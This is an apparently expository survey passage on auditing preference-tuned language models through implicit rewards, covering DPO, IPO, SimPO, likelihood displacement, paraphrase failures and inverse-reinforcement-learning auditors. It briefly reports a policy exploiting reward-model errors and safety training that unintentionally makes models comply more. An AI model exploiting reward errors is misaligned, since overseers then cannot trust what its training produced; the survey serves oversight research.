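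Some of that difference concerns values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the log-ratio between a Llama and a Gemma base model as the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model through fine-tuning. The base models differed in how they favoured words for agency (such as personal achievement) and communion (such as closeness to others), and reward models built on them differed in the same way. Words with very low probability under both models produced extreme values in the raw log-ratio, so the researchers weighted it by probability.

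The alternative is to measure each version against its own base. This is useful only if a log-ratio means roughly the same thing on different bases. Two methods from 2024 provide a test, because they apply the log-ratio of a small pair of models to a large model.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) adjusted the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. At every token, they added the difference between the logits of the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter models to the larger model's logits. This multiplies the larger model's token probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to the small untuned model's and rescales them, much as the formula for the best policy multiplies a reference by exp(r/β).

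| Test (per cent) | Small tuned model alone | Large untuned model | Large model with the small pair's ratio | Large model tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic problems solved | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, the borrowed ratio closed 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, and 91 per cent at 13B. It closed only about half the gap in arithmetic but exceeded the directly tuned model on truthfulness, which raises the average. The small tuned model does well on three of the four tests by itself, so those scores are weak evidence that the large model contributed much. On code, with a small coding model as the tuned half of the pair, the 13B model solved 65.7 per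 cent of the problems in one benchmark, while the small coding model alone solved 68.9 per cent.

In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the large model proposes several short continuations using its unmodified probabilities. The log-ratio of a small tuned and untuned pair ranks them, and the search extends the best ones. The paper shows mathematically that the reference inside the reward can differ from the model that the search steers. Guidance from 7-billion-parameter models that won only about 10 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct on the same benchmark from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0 to 20.1. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise, and takes the small pair and the large model from one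 family.

These results suggest that a log-ratio records something that is still useful on another base model. The evidence is indirect for an auditor, because the researchers measured benchmark scores and did not check whether tuning the large model directly gives the same log-ratios as tuning the small one. In the Llama 2 experiments, the small pair's ratio covered both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so it reflected skills and habits as well as preferences.

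### A new tokenizer

A new base model often comes with a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Log-ratios for single tokens then have no meaning, because the two models assign probabilities to different sets of tokens. Whole responses can still be compared. When their models' vocabularies differed, Zhou and colleagues turned the tokens back into text and encoded it with the other model's tokenizer, so that each model could give the same text a probability.

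Comparing two models partway through a response takes more care, because a badly placed token boundary distorts probabilities. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. OLMo 2 1B assigns "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after the tokens for "Hello wor", but assigns the single token " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". The word was almost never split as "wor" and "ld" in the training data, so the model gives the correct ending a low probability.

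ByteSampler avoids this problem by working in bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce and that covers the text so far, then adds up the model's probabilities for those sequences, grouped by the next byte. This gives a probability for each possible next byte, whatever the tokenizer. On English text, OLMo 2 1B needed 0.87 bits per character with bytes and 0.85 with its usual tokens, so the conversion loses very little. An auditor could compute log-ratios byte by byte between versions with different tokenizers and add them up. The method covers byte-pair encoding, the most common family of tokenizers, and is exact except for any probability that a model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce.

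Hayase and colleagues also used it to repeat the borrowing experiment with models from different developers. They applied the ratio between OLMo 2 1B Instruct and its base to Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The combination solved 76.6 per cent of school mathematics problems in a test set, compared with 55.3 for Llama alone and 51.9 for the small tuned model. On a broad knowledge test, the combination scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 27.8 for Llama alone and 35.2 for the small tuned model.

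### A missing reference

When the developers never released the reference model, an auditor can score each response by the tuned model's log-probability alone. This is equivalent to setting the missing reference probability to 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

When comparing versions, this substitution brings back the problem the reference was meant to solve. In the running example, the log-probabilities of A and C differ by 2.92 in version 1 and by 1.08 in version 2, although the developers trained a gap of 2 in both. The gaps differ because the versions had different starting points. Every extra token also lowers a response's log-probability, so a long answer scores worse than a short one unless something corrects for length.

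Leaving out the reference model can also make implicit rewards less accurate for judging answers. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can spot subtle errors and ignore style, includes four DPO models with Tülu 2 13B as their reference. Their accuracy was 57.5 to 62.1 per cent with the reference and 44.6 to 54.4 per cent without it.

The reference model is not always so important. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports little or no loss of accuracy from dropping it when the scoring model was built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a strong model that had already gone through preference tuning. The task was to pick out correct mathematical solutions, and a strong model may already assign these higher probability.

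Raw log-probability is a poor way to compare the objectives of two versions. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how often a model's likelihoods favour the preferred response in a standard set of pairs. Agreement was higher after instruction tuning, but it also rose with size among instruction-tuned models, from 62.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 at 0.5 billion parameters to about 77 per cent at seven billion. An auditor who saw that rise between two versions couldn't tell whether the developers had changed the training objective or only made the model bigger.

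## How faithfully the ratio records what was trained

Even with the right reference model, the log-ratio recovers the trained reward only if the training method's best policy has the exponential form and training reached that policy. Real training often fails to meet these conditions. Many methods have a different best policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from a policy of the exponential form, but a network can minimise that loss without reaching that policy. Experiments also show that the implicit reward can depend so strongly on wording that rephrasing the responses reverses it.

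### The assumptions behind the reading

The derivation assumes that developers maximised average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, and that the auditor knows β. It also assumes that the network could represent the exact optimum and that training reached it.

Training that stops early looks like training with a larger β. Suppose a run at β = 1 moves the log-odds between each pair of answers only half as far as the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 require. The three answers from the earlier example then have probabilities of 0.662, 0.241 and 0.097, the same as after a completed run at β = 2. An auditor who multiplies the log-ratios by the official β of 1 finds reward gaps of 0.5 instead of 1 between adjacent answers. Real runs don't fall short by the same fraction for every pair, so the relative sizes of the gaps will be wrong too.

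Shi and colleagues found that if a reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, training with the reward model still finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO can find a worse one, even with fresh preference pairs collected from the current policy. DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the one that isn't flexible enough. So two versions that learned from the same judges by different methods can have different log-ratios.

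Limited data can widen the difference. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that takes advantage of the few relevant features can reach about k log d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, these errors are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants.

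### Formulas for different training methods

How a version's log-ratio relates to a trained reward depends on the training method.

| Training method | Trained reward at the optimum, up to a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty; DPO | β × log-ratio |
| DPO with another divergence | β × f′(π/π_ref), where f defines the divergence |
| IPO | β × log-ratio, but the reward is a win rate |
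| SimPO | α × log π, with no reference model |
| Supervised fine-tuning; distillation; reinforcement learning without a penalty | no formula |

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of losses that includes DPO. Some of these losses replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance defined by a function f of the ratio π/π_ref. The reward is then β times the derivative of f. For the usual KL divergence, the derivative is the logarithm plus 1, and the 1 becomes part of the prompt offset. For the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the derivative is −π_ref/π. With the tuned probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, this gives rewards of −0.637, −1.733 and −4.710. The gaps between neighbouring answers are 1.10 and 2.98, whereas the log-ratio gives gaps of 1 and 1. An auditor who doesn't know which penalty the developers used can't tell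 whether B's reward is halfway between those of A and C.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the KL penalty and the log-ratio but trains a different reward, the probability that a judge prefers the response to one drawn from the reference model. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the IPO rewards of the three answers are 0.645, 0.431 and 0.240. The gap between two IPO rewards can't exceed 1, however strong the judges' preferences are, and the rewards change if the reference model does. Switching from DPO to IPO between versions would therefore change the implicit reward even if the judges' preferences stayed the same.

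SimPO needs no reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that SimPO's core follows from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight on the bonus, so the reward is α times the raw log-probability. In the running example with α = 1, the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing these by the reference probabilities would wrongly shrink the reward gaps from 1 and 1 to 0.49 and 0.60.

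The SimPO formula is only approximate. SimPO divides each log-probability by the number of tokens and requires a fixed margin between the two responses, and Çağatan and Akgün note that neither addition follows from the derivation. When they optimised the entropy objective directly with reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, training often became unstable and the policy exploited errors in the reward model. They suspect that SimPO is stable because of its fixed dataset and margin. If so, a model trained with SimPO could be far from the optimum that the formula assumes.

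The methods in the last row have optima that don't depend on the reference model in this way. Supervised fine-tuning is optimal when the model reproduces the distribution of the example responses, and distillation when it reproduces the teacher's. So if the earlier model already gave an excellent response as often as it appears in the examples, that response has a log-ratio of zero. Reinforcement learning without a penalty is optimal when the policy always gives the response with the highest reward, so the optimal policy contains no information about the differences in reward between the other responses. If training stops earlier, the log-ratio depends on the length of training and the step size. It still describes how behaviour changed, but it can't be converted into the reward.

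### Why the DPO loss does not single out one policy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has exactly one best policy for a given reward. The DPO loss can have many, because it contains each pair of responses only through the difference of their log-ratios. As Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out, multiplying both probabilities by the same number M leaves that difference unchanged:

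β log( M π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( M π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) = β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

This resembles a prompt offset, but a prompt offset applies to every response, so the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determines its value. Here M applies only to the two responses in the data, and any probability they lose goes to responses that no judge compared.

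If judges compare only A and B, the two policies in the table have exactly the same DPO loss at β = 1. One is the best policy, and the other gives A and B a tenth of the probabilities that the best policy gives them.

| Response | Reference | Best policy | Its log-ratio | Alternative | Its log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.450 | 0.078 | −1.852 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.173 | −0.550 | 0.017 | −2.852 |
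| C | 0.2 | 0.042 | −1.550 | 0.904 | 1.509 |

A still beats B by 1 under the alternative policy. But the model now gives C, the worst answer, 90 per cent of the time, and an auditor who read the log-ratios as a trained reward would rank C first.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states that the best policy is the only solution if the process that generates the training pairs can produce every possible response. If some responses never appear, there are other solutions, including some that give the responses in the data arbitrarily small probabilities. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (ICML 2025) attributes the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, which does not always have a unique best fit to the data. Only one minimiser of the DPO loss has the required linear relationship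 with the true reward. The paper proposes a preference model with a unique best fit, and training based on it beat DPO on open benchmarks.

Preference data for language models contain only a few of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt, so the loss leaves almost all probabilities undetermined. Those probabilities depend instead on the network and its training, which starts from the reference model, runs for a limited number of steps and can't adjust each response separately. These limits probably keep real models away from the extreme solutions, but the DPO derivation doesn't guarantee which solution they reach.

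When each pair has only one judgment, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. Jiang and colleagues note that DPO then overfits the preferences and ignores the KL penalty. As a result, the size of the implicit reward depends more on how long training lasted than on β.

### Where the lost probability goes

The fall in the probability of both responses that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw on Reddit summaries is common during DPO. Researchers call it likelihood displacement. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, explain it by showing that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the preference data. Write r_max for the highest reward of any response outside the data. The best policy for the new objective then gives each response in the data the probability

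π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) − r_max)/β − 1 )

provided that these probabilities leave some for the other responses. Suppose judges compared only B and C, so that A is outside the data. At β = 1, B falls from 0.3 to 0.041 and C from 0.2 to 0.010, while A takes the remaining 0.949. The difference between the log-ratios of B and C is still 1, as in the original best policy, where B has a probability of 0.173.

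Asadi and colleagues prove that a response in the data keeps at most 37 per cent of its reference probability if some response outside the data is at least as good. When the data contain two responses per prompt, such an outside response nearly always exists. In the example, the probability goes to the best answer only because the new objective includes a reward for A. The DPO loss contains no information about A, so it does not favour good unseen responses over bad ones.

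When Asadi and colleagues ran DPO on a seven-billion-parameter model, the sum of the two log-ratios fell steeply. A larger β kept the model closer to the reference, although the loss contains no penalty on responses outside the data. Bhatia and colleagues had found that a smaller β kept it closer, so β is a poor guide to how far a DPO model has moved from the reference.

Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that probability can move from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. This tends to happen when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, for example when both are refusals. The paper introduces a score for this similarity, based on the model's internal representations. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented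 the loss of safety.

An auditor who looked only at the two refusals would see that the preferred one had become more likely relative to the other and conclude that training had worked. Checking a wider range of answers would reveal a high log-ratio for those that comply with the request. That log-ratio correctly describes how the model changed, but the developers were trying to train the opposite change.

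Not all displacement is harmful. Won and colleagues trace displacement to updates whose ratios of tuned to reference probabilities are spread over many responses. Such updates take probability from the model's common responses and share it among rarer ones. They found that datasets for general instruction-following typically cause this kind of update, which seemed crucial for good results on that task. Narrower updates worked better for questions that test knowledge. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is a sign of failure without knowing which responses gained probability.

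### The conditions for a unique answer

Won and colleagues' theorem that the log-ratio is the only right reward for certain preference data doesn't contradict the results on multiple solutions, because it assumes that the data cover every possible response. It also assumes that every policy gives every response a probability above zero, that the preferred responses come from the reference model and that the rejected ones come from a third policy:

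π_rejected(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × ( π_ref(y) / π(y) )^β

Here π is the intended policy. In the running example, this third policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the same as tuning on the reversed rewards of −1, 0 and 1 would produce. The theorem therefore applies when developers compare the current model's responses with those of a model trained towards the opposite goal. In the usual pipeline, however, one model writes both responses.

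Won and colleagues found that real instruction datasets fit their account better than the alternative, in which preferences directly mirror the intended policy. This supports using the log-ratio rather than the raw log-probability to interpret those data. The other solutions remain possible, though, because real datasets leave out nearly all responses.

### A disputed condition on the reference model

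The equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning has also come under attack for the responses that the data do contain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that it holds only if the best policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires:

log( π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected) ) > −( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) / β

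The condition fails if the reference model favours the rejected response so strongly that tuning can't reverse the preference. Suppose a reference model answers A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent, A has a reward of 1 and C a reward of −1, and β = 1. The best policy answers A 45.1 per cent of the time and C 54.9 per cent, so it still favours the worse answer. Yang and colleagues argue that in such cases DPO optimises an advantage relative to the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences, and that training can settle on policies that have a low loss but prefer the rejected response.

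Yang and colleagues' condition isn't needed for reading a reward. By their equation, the best policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, whether the result is positive or negative. In the example, tuning raises the odds of A over C from 0.11 to 0.82, a factor of e², so the log-ratio gap is 2, the same as the trained gap. With enough comparisons of A and C, the DPO loss is also lowest at those odds. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also favours C, and call this the optimal trade-off. Their equations don't establish their claim that the two methods then pursue fundamentally different objectives.

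They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct such pairs. But the gradient's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it is one half for every pair at the start of training, however biased the reference model is. It does shrink as the policy moves further away, so a short run can stop well before the optimum.

Yang and colleagues' alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the objective for giving the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO won 32.6 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, against 28.9 per cent for DPO. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the scores were closer, at 25.2 per cent for CPO and 24.6 for DPO. To recover the reward gap for a CPO model, an auditor has to subtract a margin from the log-ratio gap, and the margin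 grows as the two responses' probabilities shrink. Without this correction, the log-ratio gap would overstate every preference in the data.

Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the family that includes DPO and IPO can leave the reference model unchanged on prompts where it is already ideal while improving it on others. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which already match the Bradley–Terry preferences for rewards of 1, 0 and −1. DPO at β = 1 would still move them to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A large implicit reward therefore doesn't show that the reference model lacked the preference.

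### Rephrased responses

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model. A year later, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that implicit rewards did clearly worse than explicit ones when the test data differed from the training data. Yong Lin, its first author, then worked with Noam Razin and others to find the cause. The result is Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

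Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. The two types differed only in that the explicit models computed a response's score from the network's final internal state, and the implicit models computed it from the log-ratio. Accuracy was the share of new pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

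In a controlled test, prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on these responses, using four small language models with three random seeds each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1. The implicit models scored 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts, so they consistently ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order.

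They then used larger, more realistic datasets, with six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The first three rows below are for reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset, and the last three are for models trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
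| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they did as well or better, although in the last row neither kind did much better than guessing. The 2024 finding therefore depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit rewards did better on new subjects.

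The weakness comes from how training changes each kind of score. An update on one pair raises an explicit reward for any response whose internal state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. These states largely reflect meaning, so paraphrases of the preferred response gain reward too. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. The update raises the probability of each token in the preferred response at its position, which lowers the probability of the alternatives there, including synonyms. It lowers the probability of the tokens in the rejected response, so their synonyms become more likely. A paraphrase of the preferred response can therefore lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected one gains it.

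In the simplest case, the model chooses among four one-word answers, "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope", each with a reference probability of 0.25. Suppose DPO at β = 1 trains a preference for "yes" over "no", and that this raises the network's raw score for "yes" by 1 and lowers its raw score for "no" by 1.

| Answer | Tuned probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.534 | 0.760 |
| sure | 0.197 | −0.240 |
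| no | 0.072 | −1.240 |
| nope | 0.197 | −0.240 |

Razin and colleagues analyze one-token responses when training adjusts only the network's final layer. They prove that the implicit model's accuracy on words absent from the training data stays at exactly 0.5, however long training lasts. If "sure" and "nope" are both absent, for example, they end up with equal rewards, although one means yes and the other no. The explicit model can rank such words correctly if the internal states separate their meanings. The proof's assumptions are strong, but the same pattern appeared in experiments that trained all the weights on responses of ordinary length.

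They ruled out three other explanations for the gap. Two were that the implicit score uses the internal states at every token and that it uses a reference model. Training an explicit model on the states at every token did not account for the gap, and neither did removing the reference from the implicit model.

The third explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph, which is a network of points joined by lines. The cycle is a closed route along the lines that visits every point once, and it is easy to check but generally hard to find. Implicit models built on the one-billion-parameter Pythia picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, against 98.0 per cent for explicit models. Yet the implicit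 models never generated a correct route, even for the graphs in the training data.

In theory, an implicit reward can show a strong and accurate preference for responses that the model almost never gives. At β = 0.1, a model can score correct routes higher by 1 while raising their probability by a factor of no more than about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model may still need about 45 million attempts to produce one.

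Surface features can also dominate the scores of single tokens. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the log-ratio to score the tokens of a correct and an incorrect answer to a school maths problem. Line breaks received large rewards in both answers, while key figures such as "$7" and "$133" did not stand out in either. By contrast, the altered salary in Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' Reddit example did stand out. Both are selected examples, so they show what can happen but not how often.

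### Two readings of one model

A language model can also state its preferences when prompted to judge responses. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared these judgments with the same model's implicit reward. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds of DPO on preferences it had produced as a judge. After each round, they checked whether the judgments and the implicit reward ranked the same response higher in each pair.

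| Round | Disagreement on pairs used in training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two unrelated methods of choosing between two responses would disagree half the time, so at that rate one method's choice gives no information about the other's. The judge may be a bigger cause of the disagreement than the implicit reward. As Zhou and colleagues note, the implicit reward usually stays close to the labels it was trained on, which came from the previous version acting as judge. Disagreement on those pairs therefore mostly means that the new version judges them differently from its predecessor. A judge that reverses half its decisions after one round of training is probably close to guessing, perhaps because the same model wrote both responses and they were about equally good.

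Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to make the two readings agree, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 improved by 14 per cent. This method doesn't help an auditor, who has to measure a finished version without changing it.

### What a measured change between versions can mean

The wording effect can make an unchanged preference look like a new one. Suppose version 1 learned to prefer "yes" to "no", as in the example above, and version 2 learned the same preference from data that used "sure" and "nope" instead. After centring, the rewards of "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope" are 1, 0, −1 and 0 in version 1, and 0, 1, 0 and −1 in version 2. The two sets of rewards have zero correlation, so the EPIC distance is 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards. Yet both versions give an affirmative answer 73.1 per cent of the time. A developer could cause such a difference by having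 a new model write the responses that judges compare.

Fixed wording can also hide a change. If version 3 learned to prefer "nope" to "sure", its rewards for "yes" and "no" would be equal. A test using only "yes" and "no" would suggest that a preference had disappeared, when it had reversed.

Averaging the implicit reward over several paraphrases fixes the problem in this example. In both version 1 and version 2, the mean reward is 0.260 for the two affirmative answers and −0.740 for the two negative ones. Averaging works here because the untrained paraphrases are tied and only dilute the trained ones.

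Razin and colleagues did not test averaging over paraphrases, but their accuracies suggest that it would often fail. In the test on agreeing with statements, paraphrases had the wrong order about 98 per cent of the time. Averaging cancels random errors, but nearly all of these errors go in the same direction, so enough paraphrases would outweigh the original wording and reverse the result. For the models trained on mathematics, accuracy on differently worded solutions was 0.515, barely above chance, so paraphrases would add almost nothing but noise. Averaging looks more promising for the chat models, whose accuracy on rephrased and translated responses was 0.602, if the errors on different paraphrases are partly independent. Zhou and colleagues averaged their judge's decisions over four prompts (two templates, each with the responses in both orders). This addresses the judge's sensitivity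 to the template and the order of the responses, but not the effect of the responses' wording on the implicit reward.

Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before taking the logarithm is safer than averaging their rewards. In versions 1 and 2, the affirmative answers have a total probability of 0.731, against 0.5 in the reference model, so their joint log-ratio is 0.380. For the negative answers it is −0.620. This method weights each wording by how often the model uses it, so the joint log-ratio of a meaning rises only if the model expresses that meaning more often. It would therefore also show displacement from refusals to compliance.

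An auditor cannot list every wording of a long answer, but can sample many responses from a version and its reference model and have a judge sort them by meaning. The log of the ratio between the two models' shares of responses with a given meaning then estimates the joint log-ratio for that meaning. The estimate depends on the judge's categories, and rare meanings need very large samples. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 contains none about 37 per cent of the time.

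## Recovering a reward from a model's outputs

Computing a log-ratio requires the probabilities two models assign to the same text, and a company selling access to a model may not reveal them. An auditor can still collect responses from a tuned model and an untuned one, then fit a reward function that scores the tuned model's responses higher. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models.

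### What a fitted reward estimates

For each prompt, the auditor takes one response from each model and labels the tuned model's response as preferred. The auditor then fits a reward to all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. The labels depend only on which model wrote each response, so the best-fitting reward is the one that best distinguishes the two models' responses.

That reward is the log-ratio, written g(y) here, with the untuned model as the reference π_ref. If each model wrote one response in a pair, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tuned model wrote y₁:

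π(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x) / [ π(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x) + π(y₂|x) π_ref(y₁|x) ] = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(y₁) − g(y₂)))

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula with g as the reward. In the running example, tuning at β = 1 raised A's probability from 0.5 to 0.784 and cut C's from 0.2 to 0.042. In pairs of A and C, A came from the tuned model 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, the gap used in training. With enough samples and a flexible enough reward function, the fit therefore recovers the log-ratio up to a prompt offset. Like the log-ratio, it gives r/β instead of r and depends on the choice of untuned model.

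In practice the fitted reward is an estimate, and the samples constrain it only for the kinds of response that the two models often give. For other responses, it depends on the features the auditor uses to build the reward function. This can help, because features that capture meaning should give paraphrases similar scores, as Razin and colleagues found for explicit reward models, whereas the raw log-ratio often does not. But two auditors who choose different features can fit different rewards to the same pair of models.

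The accuracy of a fitted reward is easy to misread because the highest possible accuracy depends on how much the two models differ. In the running example, both models often give the same answer, so even the exact trained reward ranks the tuned model's response first in only 65 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half.

### The Alignment Auditor

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) was an early application of this technique to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) object that existing methods typically return a single reward, even though many others may explain the same behaviour. Their method instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards.

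The researchers tuned the models themselves so that they would know the true reward in advance. They trained seven open models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and the task was to continue the opening of a text by about 20 tokens. On a fixed set of high-risk openings, 12 to 26 per cent of continuations were toxic before training. After training, the figure was 2 per cent or less for most models.

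They then paired continuations from each tuned model with continuations from its untuned counterpart. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the response:

R(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + …

The features φ are the language model's internal states, averaged over the response, and the weights θ are unknown. Each weight has a normal prior centered on zero. Updating this prior with the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the observed pairs gives the posterior, which stays wide for any weight that the pairs don't tightly constrain. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

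These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B. AUROC is the chance that the reward scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the tuned model's response scored higher | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior covariance | −196 | −897 |

The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so it falls as the posterior narrows. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal state, the fall of 701 that Bou and colleagues call dramatic means that the variance of a typical weight shrank by about 29 per cent. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five portions or all at once, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation that the researchers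 used to calculate the posterior. A narrow posterior can also be centred on the wrong reward if the true one is not a weighted sum of these features.

The retraining check is better evidence. The researchers tuned the untuned model again, using the average reward from each round's posterior. With the round 1 reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. The later rewards were therefore good enough to reproduce the detoxification, although other rewards might pass the same test.

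The posterior can also flag responses for which the reward is unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward distinguished the affected responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, against about 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier's score. An auditor could exclude such responses when comparing versions. The variance also correlated with a response's distance from the training data at 0.989, but much of this correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features.

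This reward depends only on the response, so it assumes there are no prompt offsets. The assumption does little harm for toxicity, since an insult is toxic after almost any prompt. It is more doubtful for helpfulness, where "Yes, that's safe" can be a good answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another. Bou and colleagues repeated the exercise with a helpfulness reward, and the tuned model's response scored higher in about 73 per cent of pairs.

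Features can also reintroduce prompt offsets. Legal answers share a vocabulary, so a weight on legal vocabulary raises the score of every legal answer, just as a prompt offset would. Both responses to a legal question contain that vocabulary, so comparing them provides little information about the weight, and the prior keeps it near zero. A comparison between a legal answer and a recipe would then depend largely on the prior.

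### Giving extra weight to misfit pairs

For some pairs, the fitted reward ranks the untuned model's response first or scores the two responses almost equally. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, call these pairs failures and train a second part of the reward function on them with stricter requirements. They used 20,000 pairs for each of four small detoxified models and took the features for all four from the same separate text encoder. When they retrained a model on the resulting reward, about 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9 per cent for a standard fit and 4 per cent for the true reward.

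Their measurements of the reward itself are less favourable. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A STARC distance of 0 means a perfect match with the true reward.

| Method | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found with true toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

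The paper's text reports the lowest distance for the version without labels, but its results show the opposite. An auditor would have to use the version without labels, because the true labels are unknown in a real audit.

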